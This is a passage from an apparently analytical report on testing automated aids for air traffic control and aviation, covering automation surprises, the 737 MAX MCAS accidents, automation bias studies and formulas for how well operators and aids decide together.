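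The controllers trusted an agent less as they saw it repeat a mistake. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust an agent that is safe and easy to understand if it does not work to their standards. This conclusion matters if controllers are to use the agent. It also shows a limit of expert grading, because a controller's standards include style as well as safety.

### What a pass would mean for a program

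Suppose a later version of Hawk passes in all four competencies. For a trainee, a pass leads to advanced training and later to supervised work with real traffic. The college's record justifies this. According to NATS (2026), government inspectors found that nearly all its apprentices progress to live training.

That record is about people, and instructors can infer much more from the few hours of work the examination samples because a person who has one of the abilities a controller needs usually has the others. Someone who can plan ahead for a dozen aircraft in Medway can also understand a pilot who uses the wrong phrase, notice that a reported height makes no sense, and ask for help. The examination doesn't need to test all of these abilities because almost every candidate already has them.

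A program has only the abilities its developers built or trained into it. Hawk could pass without being able to understand speech, because the examination leaves out communication. It might also be unable to recognise that a situation is outside its rules. Some of the tested skills mean less in a program. One objective is to stay focused as traffic levels change, which is difficult for a tired trainee, but an examiner learns almost nothing about a program by assessing this.

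Performance in Medway may not carry over to other sectors either. An earlier trial with recorded traffic, which Karp and Iannotta describe in the magazine *Aerospace America*, provides a little evidence. An agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers handled the layer above and then commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results promising, but that is much less informative than a grade for each competency.

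A program does not need every human ability. An aid that only suggests instructions, for example, can leave the radio to the controller. But its developers then have to list the abilities that the examiners took for granted, most of which do not need listing for a trainee. For each one, they have to show either that the program has it or that the controller will supply it.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a hypothetical case study, describes an agent that learned by trial and error in simulation, passed the examination, and is beginning to recommend instructions for real traffic to a supervising controller. The simulator gave it complete and accurate data. In real operation, a radar gap or an outdated flight plan could make its advice wrong without the agent or the controller detecting the problem. A human trainee can explain a decision to a supervisor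 in terms controllers use, but this agent's decisions come from a neural network, and its developers may not be able to explain them.

The agent in the case study also stops learning before the live trial begins. Trainees improve under supervision, which is partly why a college can safely pass people who are not yet ready to work alone. The agent's developers would see where it fails during supervised operation, but it would not improve until they changed it. The examiners would not have tested the changed version.

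## Automation surprise and what tests of the automation alone leave out

The examiners who graded Hawk and Falcon watched the programs control traffic by themselves. In real operation, a controller who supervises such a program has to know what it is doing and what it will do next. An automation surprise occurs when the program does something the controller did not expect, which can happen even if the program makes no mistake. Most of the evidence comes from airline cockpits, where pilots supervise a flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route and control the aircraft's height and speed.

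### How a surprise develops

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected pilots' accounts of automation surprises. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where the display showed the descent starting, it stayed level. By the time the pilots had worked out why, their speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. The aircraft accelerated to its maximum speed, and the steep descent set off an alert at air traffic control.

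The computer had followed its stored data throughout, so a test that compared its commands with its inputs would have recorded a success.

Other surprises develop similarly. The automation first does something that the crew did not directly ask for, often by changing mode. A mode is a setting that determines which targets the automation follows and how. Pilots select most modes themselves, but the system can also switch modes on its own, for example to protect the aircraft's speed when a pilot commands too steep a climb. The only sign may be a few letters changing on a display. If the crew miss the change, they go on expecting the old behaviour until the aircraft does something odd.

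Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude that surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction and gives weak feedback to a crew whose understanding of it has gaps. They found that crews usually detect the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, and by then there may be too little time to recover. Automation can also hide a growing problem. For example, an autopilot may silently compensate for ice that reduces lift on one side, until the autopilot reaches the limit of its authority and the pilots have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control.

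According to Woods and Sarter, designers often respond to these events by saying that the system "performed as designed". That may be true, but a system can meet its specification and still behave in ways a crew cannot follow.

Experience does not reliably close the gaps in pilots' understanding. In Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe's *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, 178 airline pilots explained surprises caused by automation that was working properly. In one, a pilot entered a new, lower altitude during a climb, but the aircraft kept climbing because the autopilot had already begun to capture the previous altitude and was no longer responding to new entries. Only 49 per cent of the pilots who considered this event gave consistently acceptable explanations. The figure was 83 per cent for overshooting a sharp turn, which can also happen when a pilot flies by hand,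 but 21 per cent for missing a height restriction, an event that depended on the computer's hidden calculations. Neither flying hours nor experience with automation predicted which pilots would explain the surprises well.

### Surprises planted in simulators

Sarter and Woods designed a simulator study from the pilots' accounts and from observations of training. Twenty airline pilots flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown the type in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in aircraft with this kind of automation. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as copilot and air traffic controller, while an observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilots did and said.

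Most pilots handled the routine tasks well. They had much more trouble with less common ones:

| Task | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 16 did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 15 did not name both |
| Leave the automatic approach mode after it has captured the approach path | 7 knew no method, and only 3 knew all three |
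| Use the approach mode to start the descent | 8 did not first lower the altitude setting, so the aircraft stayed level |

The first result matters because, below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward to take-off power. If a pilot pulls them back to stop the aircraft without disconnecting the automatic throttle, they will move forward again. Three of the sixteen pilots realised they had missed this step when the investigators asked about it directly, and two others said they would hold the levers back by hand "just in case".

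The pilots only described an abandoned take-off, so these results do not measure how often pilots would fail in flight. The approach descent is stronger evidence because the pilots engaged the mode, and the eight who had not lowered the altitude setting were surprised when nothing happened. Five of the eight had flown the aircraft in service. Sarter and Woods also switched off the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display that had shown the guidance.

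More capable automation in later aircraft did not solve the problem. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) ran full simulated flights on the Airbus A320 and again found mode errors and surprises. They also found more opportunities for pilots to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. They suggest that the A320's greater autonomy and the closer links between its systems may be responsible.

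An MIT experiment tested one A320 mode error. On the original A320 panel, pilots used the same knob and display to set either an angle of descent or a vertical speed. The figure "-32" could mean a descent at 3.2 degrees or at 3,200 feet per minute. At 140 knots, a 3.2-degree descent is about 790 feet per minute, so a pilot who meant to set the angle but was in vertical speed mode would descend about four times as fast as intended. Investigators suspected this confusion in the crash of an A320 near Strasbourg in 1992.

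Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, had twelve airline pilots fly approaches with a similar panel. They told the pilots the study was about when the runway became visible. On the fourth approach, an experimenter acting as copilot secretly selected vertical speed instead of angle. One pilot noticed the steep descent immediately and had the mode corrected. Another took control after losing about 1,500 feet. Six acted only after losing about 2,800 feet, which would have been too late to avoid the ground at Strasbourg. The other four took no action before the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

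The steep descent confused and concerned all twelve pilots. Some asked for air brakes or a slightly shallower angle without noticing that the autopilot was no longer following an angle. It was holding the selected descent rate of 3,200 feet per minute. Only one pilot, who reacted immediately, identified the cause.

The experiment probably overstates how often A320 crews would fail to notice the mode error. None of the pilots had flown the A320 or used its transparent head-up display, which did not show the autopilot's mode, and the briefing encouraged them to look outside. The simulator also had no ground proximity warning, to match the Strasbourg aircraft. Johnson and Pritchett describe two earlier incidents with the same mode confusion, at Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990. Both crews recovered, the Gatwick crew after a ground proximity warning. The experiment still shows convincingly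 that competent pilots can see an alarming descent and not work out which mode is causing it.

After pilots notice an automation surprise, they still have to recover from it. In Nikolic and Sarter's *Beyond Automation Surprises* (2005), twelve Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario with an experimenter's accomplice as copilot. The pilots generally completed the flight successfully, but they varied considerably in how they handled disturbances to the flight path. Poor feedback delayed detection, which made the disturbances worse. The pilots seldom tried to diagnose the cause, partly because they had too little time and knew too little about the automation. Pilots who have not found the cause may face the same problem again a few minutes later.

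### Surprises in airline service

Automation surprises are fairly common in service but rarely serious. De Boer and Hurts (*Automation surprise*, 2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10 per cent of the surprises they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong height or speed. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a further analysis of the same survey, gives a median of 28 flights a month, so a typical pilot had a surprise on roughly one flight in 110. Only one of the reported surprises damaged an aircraft.

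These figures explain why experimenters plant surprises instead of waiting for them. If simulated flights were like ordinary ones, a study would need about 1,100 to produce one surprise that led to an undesired state. But planted events can't show how often surprises happen. To estimate the risk in service, an investigator needs both kinds of evidence:

rate of harmful surprises = how often the situation arises × share of crews who do not recover in time

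If crews select the wrong descent mode once in 100,000 approaches and 10 per cent of them do not recover in time, a fleet that makes five million approaches a year would have five harmful surprises a year. Field data are the better source for how often crews select the wrong mode, but how often they fail to recover usually has to be measured in a simulator because there are too few real cases. If crews failed as often as in Johnson and Pritchett's study, where ten of twelve pilots acted too late or not at all, the fleet would have about 42 harmful surprises a year. The realism of the simulator test therefore matters a great deal even when the situation is rare.

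The Dutch survey asked pilots about the last surprise they could remember, so it misses surprises that nobody noticed and probably overrepresents memorable ones. Pilots named a system malfunction as a cause in 63 per cent of the events. *Models of Automation Surprise* interprets this as a sign that pilots understood the system poorly, because aircraft systems are so reliable. That is plausible, but the survey did not check the pilots' accounts against maintenance records, so some of the surprises may have been caused by real faults.

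Simulators revealed gaps in knowledge that pilots did not know they had. One of Sarter and Woods's participants said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can fly for years with a few familiar modes and never have to abandon a take-off below 64 knots, so these gaps can go unnoticed. Sarter and Woods found more problems, and more serious ones, than earlier surveys had led them to expect, particularly among the experienced pilots.

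Pilots in airline service reported problems that tests in a single training simulator would probably have missed. Sarter and Woods's survey of 135 pilots at one airline produced 54 reports of trouble with data entry, mostly because the airline's aircraft had three slightly different versions of the software. An entry that worked in one aircraft could fail in another, and some of these failures contributed to flying at the wrong altitude. The Dutch survey linked automation surprises to duty periods of more than eight hours, an effect that an hour in a simulator cannot reproduce.

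The French accident investigation agency, BEA, began a study after a series of accidents and serious incidents in the late 2000s in which crews had abandoned a landing and climbed away. It identified surprise and difficulty managing the automatic systems among the features these events shared. Woods and Sarter describe the evidence as a funnel. Simulators show many breakdowns between crews and automation, and the same breakdowns occasionally occur in service without serious harm. In a few cases, other problems are also present and an accident results.

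### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing ran simulator tests of how pilots would respond to a failure of MCAS, the automatic nose-down system on the 737 MAX. The tests failed to predict what happened in service because they left out much of what a crew would face.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, a high reading from one of the two angle sensors was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would start again five seconds later if the high reading continued.

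*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes tests in which Boeing made the stabiliser in an engineering simulator move at the same rate and for the same length of time as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the control column getting heavier and see the nose going down. Boeing did not simulate a false sensor reading or any other specific cause, because it wanted to assess the response to unwanted MCAS movement whatever its cause.

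Boeing also assumed, following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that pilots would readily recognise the movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the column and follow the procedure they had memorised. It therefore rated the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the system's safety requirements would be. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots evaluated the hazards again in a moving simulator, but the rating stayed the same.

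The false sensor reading that activates MCAS also sets off other warnings. On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, started during take-off. The left and right airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed. MCAS began pushing the nose down only after the crew had retracted the flaps, when they were already trying to make sense of several other warnings.

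In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues reconstruct the flight from the pilots' side. The crew did not know that MCAS existed. The captain countered 21 successive activations with the switches on the control wheel but did not tell the first officer. He then handed over control, and the first officer did not use the switches enough to overcome MCAS.

The column added to the confusion. If the autopilot pushes the nose down by mistake, pulling the column back stops the stabiliser. Boeing disabled this cut-out while MCAS was active, because MCAS is meant to work when a pilot is pulling back. Pilots could not see whether pulling back would stop the stabiliser or not. MCAS was entirely predictable to its designers, and it did what they had built it to do when the sensor falsely reported a steep angle.

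A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same sensor fault on its previous flight. They countered several MCAS activations, noticed that the aircraft kept trimming itself nose-down, and cut off electric power to the stabiliser. They trimmed manually for the rest of the flight and landed safely. In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also used the cut-out switches, but by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column. From the recorded data, they appear to have later turned the power back on. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

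None of these three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Investigators studied the flights because two of them had crashed, so the two-in-three crash rate is not an estimate of how often crews would fail. But the differences between the crews' responses show that Boeing could not treat the crew's response as a fixed part of the design.

Boeing's simulator test differed from the real failure in the information it gave the pilots. The simulated stabiliser may have moved exactly as it would in service, and simulating that movement more accurately would have made no difference. Pilots in the simulator had only to recognise one clear symptom, the moving stabiliser. The real failure produced several symptoms, starting with the stick shaker, so the Lion Air crew had to decide which problem to deal with first. Testing the movement "regardless of underlying cause", as Boeing did, would have been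 valid only if the cause did not affect what else the pilots saw, heard and felt.

The choice of pilots may also have made the test results too optimistic. According to a Reuters story carried by Air101 (2019), Boeing used test pilots, who are probably better than most airline pilots at diagnosing an unfamiliar fault. Like other operators in simulators, they may have been expecting something to go wrong.

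Later reviews criticised both the assumptions and Boeing's use of them. An international panel of regulators found that pilots may take much longer to recognise a malfunction than the test guidance assumed (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The panel also found that the FAA had very few human factors specialists on its certification staff (BNN Bloomberg, *How a Dumbed Down Calculation Helped Boeing Certify 737 Max Jet*). GAMA (2023), an association of aircraft manufacturers, was still working through the recommendations four years later. Its main topics included assumptions about crews, pilots' response times and how to choose representative pilots for tests.

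### Testing with the underlying failure

Simulators are still worth using despite the problems with Boeing's tests. Karp and Iannotta report that the NTSB recommended assessing how all the possible alerts affect pilots' recognition and response before the MAX returned to service. A simulator is the obvious place to do this safely. If testers put a false reading into the simulated sensor, it should trigger the stick shaker and make the instruments disagree, provided the simulator models those links. When Boeing redesigned MCAS, a board of specialists examined whether airline pilots could reasonably manage its failures. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the board did part of this work in Boeing's engineering simulator.

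The most elaborate simulator is not always necessary. Sarter and Woods decided against a full-mission simulator partly because of its cost and partly because they did not need aircraft motion or an outside view. Their trainer reproduced the automation and its displays, which was enough to reveal gaps in pilots' knowledge. It would have been less suitable for studying MCAS, where the vibration and the force on the column were part of the problem.

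The number of crews is harder to reduce. Suppose 20 per cent of airline crews would fail to cope with a particular fault. A test with twelve crews would have a 93 per cent chance of including at least one failure. If only 2 per cent would fail, the chance would fall to 22 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent would take 149 crews. A given fault can also surprise each crew only once. Investigators can save time by planting several unrelated faults in one flight, as Sarter and Woods did, but each fault makes the crew more likely to expect another.

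Testers also have to choose which faults to plant. Sarter and Woods could draw on what pilots had reported from service, but nobody has such reports for an aid that is not yet in use. Barshi and colleagues suggest that designers first check the design on paper, by listing the automation's possible states and comparing them with what the pilot can see. If the same action can have different effects in situations that look identical to the pilot, they have found a likely surprise. The MCAS cut-out would fail this check. Barshi and colleagues did their analysis after the accidents, when they knew where to look, so it doesn't show that designers would have picked out this problem from a complete model of the aircraft. But the check is much cheaper than recruiting crews, and testers could use it to choose which situations to give the crews.

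### Learned systems

The check is harder to apply to automation that has learned its behaviour from data. A flight management system has named modes and written rules, so an engineer can look up when it will switch modes. A neural network may change its behaviour just as abruptly, with no label to show on a display. Its developers can run it in thousands of simulated situations, look for small changes in the input that produce large changes in its decisions, and then test operators in those situations. This would find some likely surprises, but only among the situations that the simulator can produce.

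*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) describes a danger that applies to both kinds of automation. A system can act correctly according to its model of the world when that model is wrong, as MCAS did when it responded to a steep angle that did not exist. The article argues that this old risk is growing as people deploy increasingly autonomous systems. A test that always gives the automation accurate data can't reveal this risk, however many decisions it includes.

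Better feedback could help operators notice the difference sooner. For example, the display that marked which aircraft Hawk and Falcon were taking into account let a controller see if a program had overlooked one. But neither program had learned its behaviour from data, and a test of whether such a display prevents surprises would need to measure how quickly controllers notice a planted error while they are responsible for the traffic.

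Updates may also surprise operators who have learned how the old version behaves, even if the new one makes better decisions. Three slightly different versions of one flight management system confused pilots at a single airline, and the engineers on the X-62A changed their programs almost daily. Developers who retrain an aid would therefore have to repeat some of the tests with operators, including people used to the old version.

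## How well operator and aid decide together

Even an aid that never surprises its operator will sometimes give wrong advice, which the operator must notice and reject. Whether operators decide better with an aid than without one therefore depends on how they treat good and bad advice. Scoring people and automation separately doesn't measure this, so the third claim needs its own test.

### Calculating the pair's success

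Suppose an aid recommends an action, and the operator either accepts it or makes their own decision. Five probabilities determine how often the pair decides correctly:

- a: the aid's advice is right.
- r: the operator accepts the advice when it is right.
- w: the operator accepts the advice when it is wrong.
- h1: the operator decides correctly after rejecting right advice.
- h0: the operator decides correctly after rejecting wrong advice.

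joint success = a × [r + (1 − r) × h1] + (1 − a) × (1 − w) × h0

When the aid is right, the operator can succeed by accepting its advice or by rejecting it and still deciding correctly. If the aid is wrong, the operator has to reject its advice and then find a correct answer.

In a hypothetical case, the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and operators accept 80 per cent of its right advice and 60 per cent of its wrong advice. Without the aid, operators decide correctly in 85 per cent of the situations where it would be right and 50 per cent of those where it would be wrong. The same rates apply when they reject its advice and decide for themselves.

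| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 85% | 50% | 81.5% |
| Aid alone | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Operator with aid | 97% | 20% | 89.3% |

A matched-scenario comparison would give only the overall success rates, 81.5 per cent for the pair and 90 per cent for the aid alone. By that measure, the pair does much better than the operator alone and almost as well as the aid alone. But when the aid is wrong, the operator's success falls from 50 to 20 per cent. This drop matters because catching the aid's mistakes is a main reason for having an operator supervise it.

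Subtracting the operator's solo score from the joint score separates the errors the aid prevents from those it causes:

change from adding the aid = a × r × (1 − h1) − (1 − a) × w × h0

Here the aid prevents errors in 10.8 per cent of situations and causes them in 3 per cent, so it lowers the error rate by 7.8 percentage points overall. If the errors it causes are on average more than 3.6 times as serious as those it prevents, adding the aid does more harm than good. Operator and aid together would do better than the aid alone if operators accepted less than 46 per cent of its wrong advice.

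The calculation assumes that operators who reject wrong advice are no better at the decision than operators in general. If they reject it mainly when they already know the right answer, h0 could be close to 100 per cent. The pair would then succeed in 40 per cent of the situations where the aid is wrong, and in 91.3 per cent overall. Investigators therefore have to measure h0 from actual rejections rather than take it from solo runs. Over the years, h0 may also fall if operators lose skill.

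### Flight planning with a flawed recommendation

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested how a program's suggestions affected 30 airline pilots who had to change an aircraft's route in flight. Ten pilots sketched their own routes on a map, and the program calculated the fuel and time. Another ten could also ask it for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the program suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem. Every pilot worked through the same four cases.

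In the second case, thunderstorms blocked the way from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago. Going north was better because of the winds, and the southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used 3 per cent more fuel. All ten pilots who received an automatic suggestion went north, as did nine of the ten who could ask for one, but only six of those who sketched. Three of the sketching pilots never looked at the wind map.

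In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program wrongly treated the weather forecast as certain, so it automatically suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. Four of the ten pilots who received this suggestion chose the route, as did three of those who could request a suggestion and one of those who sketched routes.

In the formula, w was 40 per cent for the automatic suggestion, but judging by the sketching group, about one pilot in ten would have chosen the route anyway. Without such a group, an experimenter would attribute all four choices to the aid. The numbers are too small to settle the matter, since chance alone would produce a difference as large as four against one about 30 per cent of the time.

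If the results are taken at face value, the automatic suggestion raised the share of pilots choosing well by 40 percentage points when it was good and lowered it by 30 points when it was flawed. If both kinds of error mattered equally, automatic suggestions would help overall if more than about 43 per cent were good. But flying between severe thunderstorms is much worse than arriving eight minutes late. If it were 100 times as bad, about 98.7 per cent of suggestions would have to be good for them to help overall.

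Pilots who took the program's flawed route had often explored alternatives first. Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one general direction, compared with five of the ten who sketched. Several plotted a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and returned to the program's route without considering how uncertain the forecast was. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Counting how often pilots looked at alternatives would therefore have overstated how well they supervised the program.

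The first case suggests why sketching sometimes helped. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with access to the program's suggestions took its route past a storm, but only two of the ten who sketched chose that route. Six of the other eight stayed farther from the storm. Sketching a route one leg at a time required them to zoom in on the map, where they could see how close the storm might come. Layton and colleagues considered all these routes reasonable, but they had not predicted the difference. They admitted that they, like the pilots, had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast. Since researchers studying this very question missed the effect, developers are unlikely to predict it reliably from an aid's design.

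*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* combines the pilots' results with those of 27 airline dispatchers. It concludes that an early suggestion affects how people assess the situation as well as which answer they choose. Showing the suggestion only after operators have formed their own view might reduce this effect, but many control tasks leave no time for that. Unaided planning can also produce poor routes. One pilot who sketched a route to San Antonio went all the way round the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than the better western route needed.

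### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied both kinds in pilots.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. Over eight sessions of about eight minutes each, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them the map and gauges were always accurate.

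| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 that the aid missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid would have scored 88 if it could have pressed the buttons itself, almost the same as the students who used it. Those students missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without the aid. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, which makes w about 65 per cent, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

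In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students with an aid did better overall than those without one, although the abstract says the reverse. The abstract's claim is true of the events the aid missed. The overall advantage of having the aid would have disappeared if it had failed on about 20 per cent of events and the students had still relied on it in the same way.

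The comparison probably exaggerates the harm. On the six unannounced events, Skitka counted any response, even a wrong one, as noticing the event, which helps explain why participants without the aid scored almost perfectly. The participants were also students doing an unfamiliar task for course credit.

But professional pilots make similar errors. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), nearly all the pilots in one simulator study shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they later said such a message was not enough evidence. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots sometimes remembered seeing evidence that had not been there. Asking operators afterwards whether they checked the aid's advice is therefore a poor substitute for recording what they looked at.

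These errors were hard to reduce. In Skitka's second experiment, 48 students worked alone and another 96 worked in pairs. Having a second person watch the instruments made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Students whom Skitka taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

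In their study of pilots, Mosier and colleagues tried to make some of them feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful to begin with, so this is weak evidence that an airline could get the same result by stressing accountability.

### Showing how confident the aid is

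Developers often try to help operators judge advice by showing how the aid reached it. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, using a NASA program that recommends where to divert an aircraft when it can't land at its destination. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators and had to divert six aircraft in each of six scenarios, under time pressure.

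In two scenarios the program gave only its recommendation and basic facts such as the runway's length. In two more it added the probability of landing at the first attempt. In the last two it also gave reasons. The pilots could always look up the weather reports and approach charts behind a recommendation. The program rated half of the recommended diversions as low risk, with at least an 80 per cent chance of landing at the first attempt. The others were risky, with a 40 to 65 per cent chance, but were the best it could find.

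The pilots checked the weather or charts for 61 to 65 per cent of recommendations when they saw no probability, but for only 28 to 44 per cent when they did. Seeing the probability also reduced how often they looked at other airports for low-risk aircraft, from 74 per cent of the time to about 38, but they still did so about three-quarters of the time for high-risk aircraft. Adding reasons made no clear difference to how much they checked.

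The pilots also reported more trust when the program explained more. According to the paper's abstract, they agreed with the program's recommendations more often too, but the effect of the explanations on agreement was not statistically significant. Agreement was already high, at 73 to 95 per cent, which left little room for an increase.

Less checking is helpful if it saves time on good recommendations but dangerous if it lets bad ones through. Sadler and colleagues could not tell which had happened, because the program always recommended the option that its calculations rated best. The study therefore gives no estimate of w. Suppose that only pilots who check can detect a bad recommendation, and that half of them do. If checking fell from 64 to 30 per cent, roughly as it did for low-risk aircraft, w would rise from 68 to 85 per cent.

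Testing this would require some wrong recommendations that came with a reassuring probability. The faults would also have to vary, because a pilot who reads the weather report can discover that the program misjudged it, but probably not that the report itself is out of date.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Acceptance may be a poor measure of how good advice is, even though developers can count it easily. In an earlier study, Hilburn, Westin and Borst recorded how air traffic controllers resolved conflicts, then presented the controllers' own solutions to them as a program's advice. The controllers rejected 25 per cent of these solutions.

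Westin, Borst and Hilburn tried to find out why in a follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Fourteen Swedish controllers each solved the same two-aircraft conflict four times by hand, with other traffic scenarios in between to disguise the repetition. Two weeks later they received advice based either on their own usual solution or on a colleague's different one. All the advice would have kept the aircraft apart.

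The nine trainees accepted 77.8 per cent of the advice based on their own solutions and 66.7 per cent of the rest. With only 18 pieces of advice of each kind, this difference was not significant. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice they received, regardless of kind. Some said afterwards that they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

Inconsistency may explain some of the earlier rejections. Ten of the 14 controllers solved the conflict the same way all four times, by at least one of Westin and colleagues' definitions. But a controller could be consistent in which aircraft passed behind the other and inconsistent in which one received the instruction. The controllers' stated preferences did not always match their actions either. Seven consistently sent the first aircraft behind the second, but none chose that solution when asked how they would prefer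 to solve the conflict.

The experienced controllers also saw some advice labelled as a person's and some as a program's. They rated the advice labelled as a person's as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels. With so few controllers, this is only weak evidence that people may rate advice lower because they think it comes from a program.

The formula shows why a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that an aid is working well. The overall rate is a × r + (1 − a) × w, or 78 per cent in the invented case. Another group of operators could have the same overall rate with the same aid by accepting 86 per cent of its advice when it is right and 6 per cent when it is wrong. Their joint success would be 92.8 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent for the first group. To distinguish the two groups, investigators need an independent judgement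 of whether each piece of advice was right.

### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the systems are long out of date, but the invented case follows the same pattern.

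Better AI makes it harder for an operator to improve the average. If the aid in the invented case were right 99 per cent of the time, an operator who rejected all its wrong advice would raise the share of correct decisions by only half a percentage point. Rejecting a fifth of its right advice would lower that share by three points. An operator could still be worth having if the few errors they caught were severe, but a count of correct decisions would not show this. The general pattern also does not rule out gains with a particular aid, as in Homola's runs at double traffic.

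The formula can make it easy to miss that people may do no better with an accurate aid than without it. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked what was wrong and what to do. When language models were given the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used other sources of their choice. The models were older ones, and the participants were not doctors.

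Part of the trouble was that people gave the models incomplete information, so the aid's own accuracy, a, was lower when people used it than when the researchers tested it alone. The same could happen with any aid that depends on what the operator enters. In Layton's third case, pilots who asked for a route with no turbulence or rain got the dangerous suggestion, while those who allowed a little of each got a better one. A developer who always entered sensible limits would have overestimated how well the program would advise pilots.

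### Telling operators that the aid won

If an aid beats people in a simulator, its developers will probably tell the operators. Operators might then accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected, but they might also check the aid's advice less. None of the experiments above tested the effect of such an announcement, though several studied how people respond to information about an aid's reliability.

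People can respond sensibly in written scenarios. Skitka asked 70 students which of two aircraft engines to shut down when a computer and the gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each source was. Most chose the more reliable source, whether it was the computer or the gauges, and the group showed no overall preference for automation. Skitka concludes that people in the earlier experiments followed wrong instructions because they had not looked at the gauges, rather than because they had looked and dismissed the readings. But these students had both sources in front of them and nothing else to do, which is seldom true in a cockpit.

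Professional experience can change how people respond to the same reliability figures. In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024), 37 student military pilots and 37 operational aircrew had five seconds to choose between two images of a ground target. One came from a human controller and the other from an AI drone, each with a stated reliability of between 20 and 90 per cent. The operational aircrew chose the AI's image 72 per cent of the time when the AI had the higher figure, and the human's image 89 per cent of the time when the human did. When the figures were equal, they chose the human's image 71 per cent of the time.

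A published result showing that an aid outperformed people may therefore influence experienced operators less than developers hope. Marchand and colleagues selected pairs of images in which people were equally likely to choose either one, so the experiment measures the aircrew's preference, not whether they relied on the right source.

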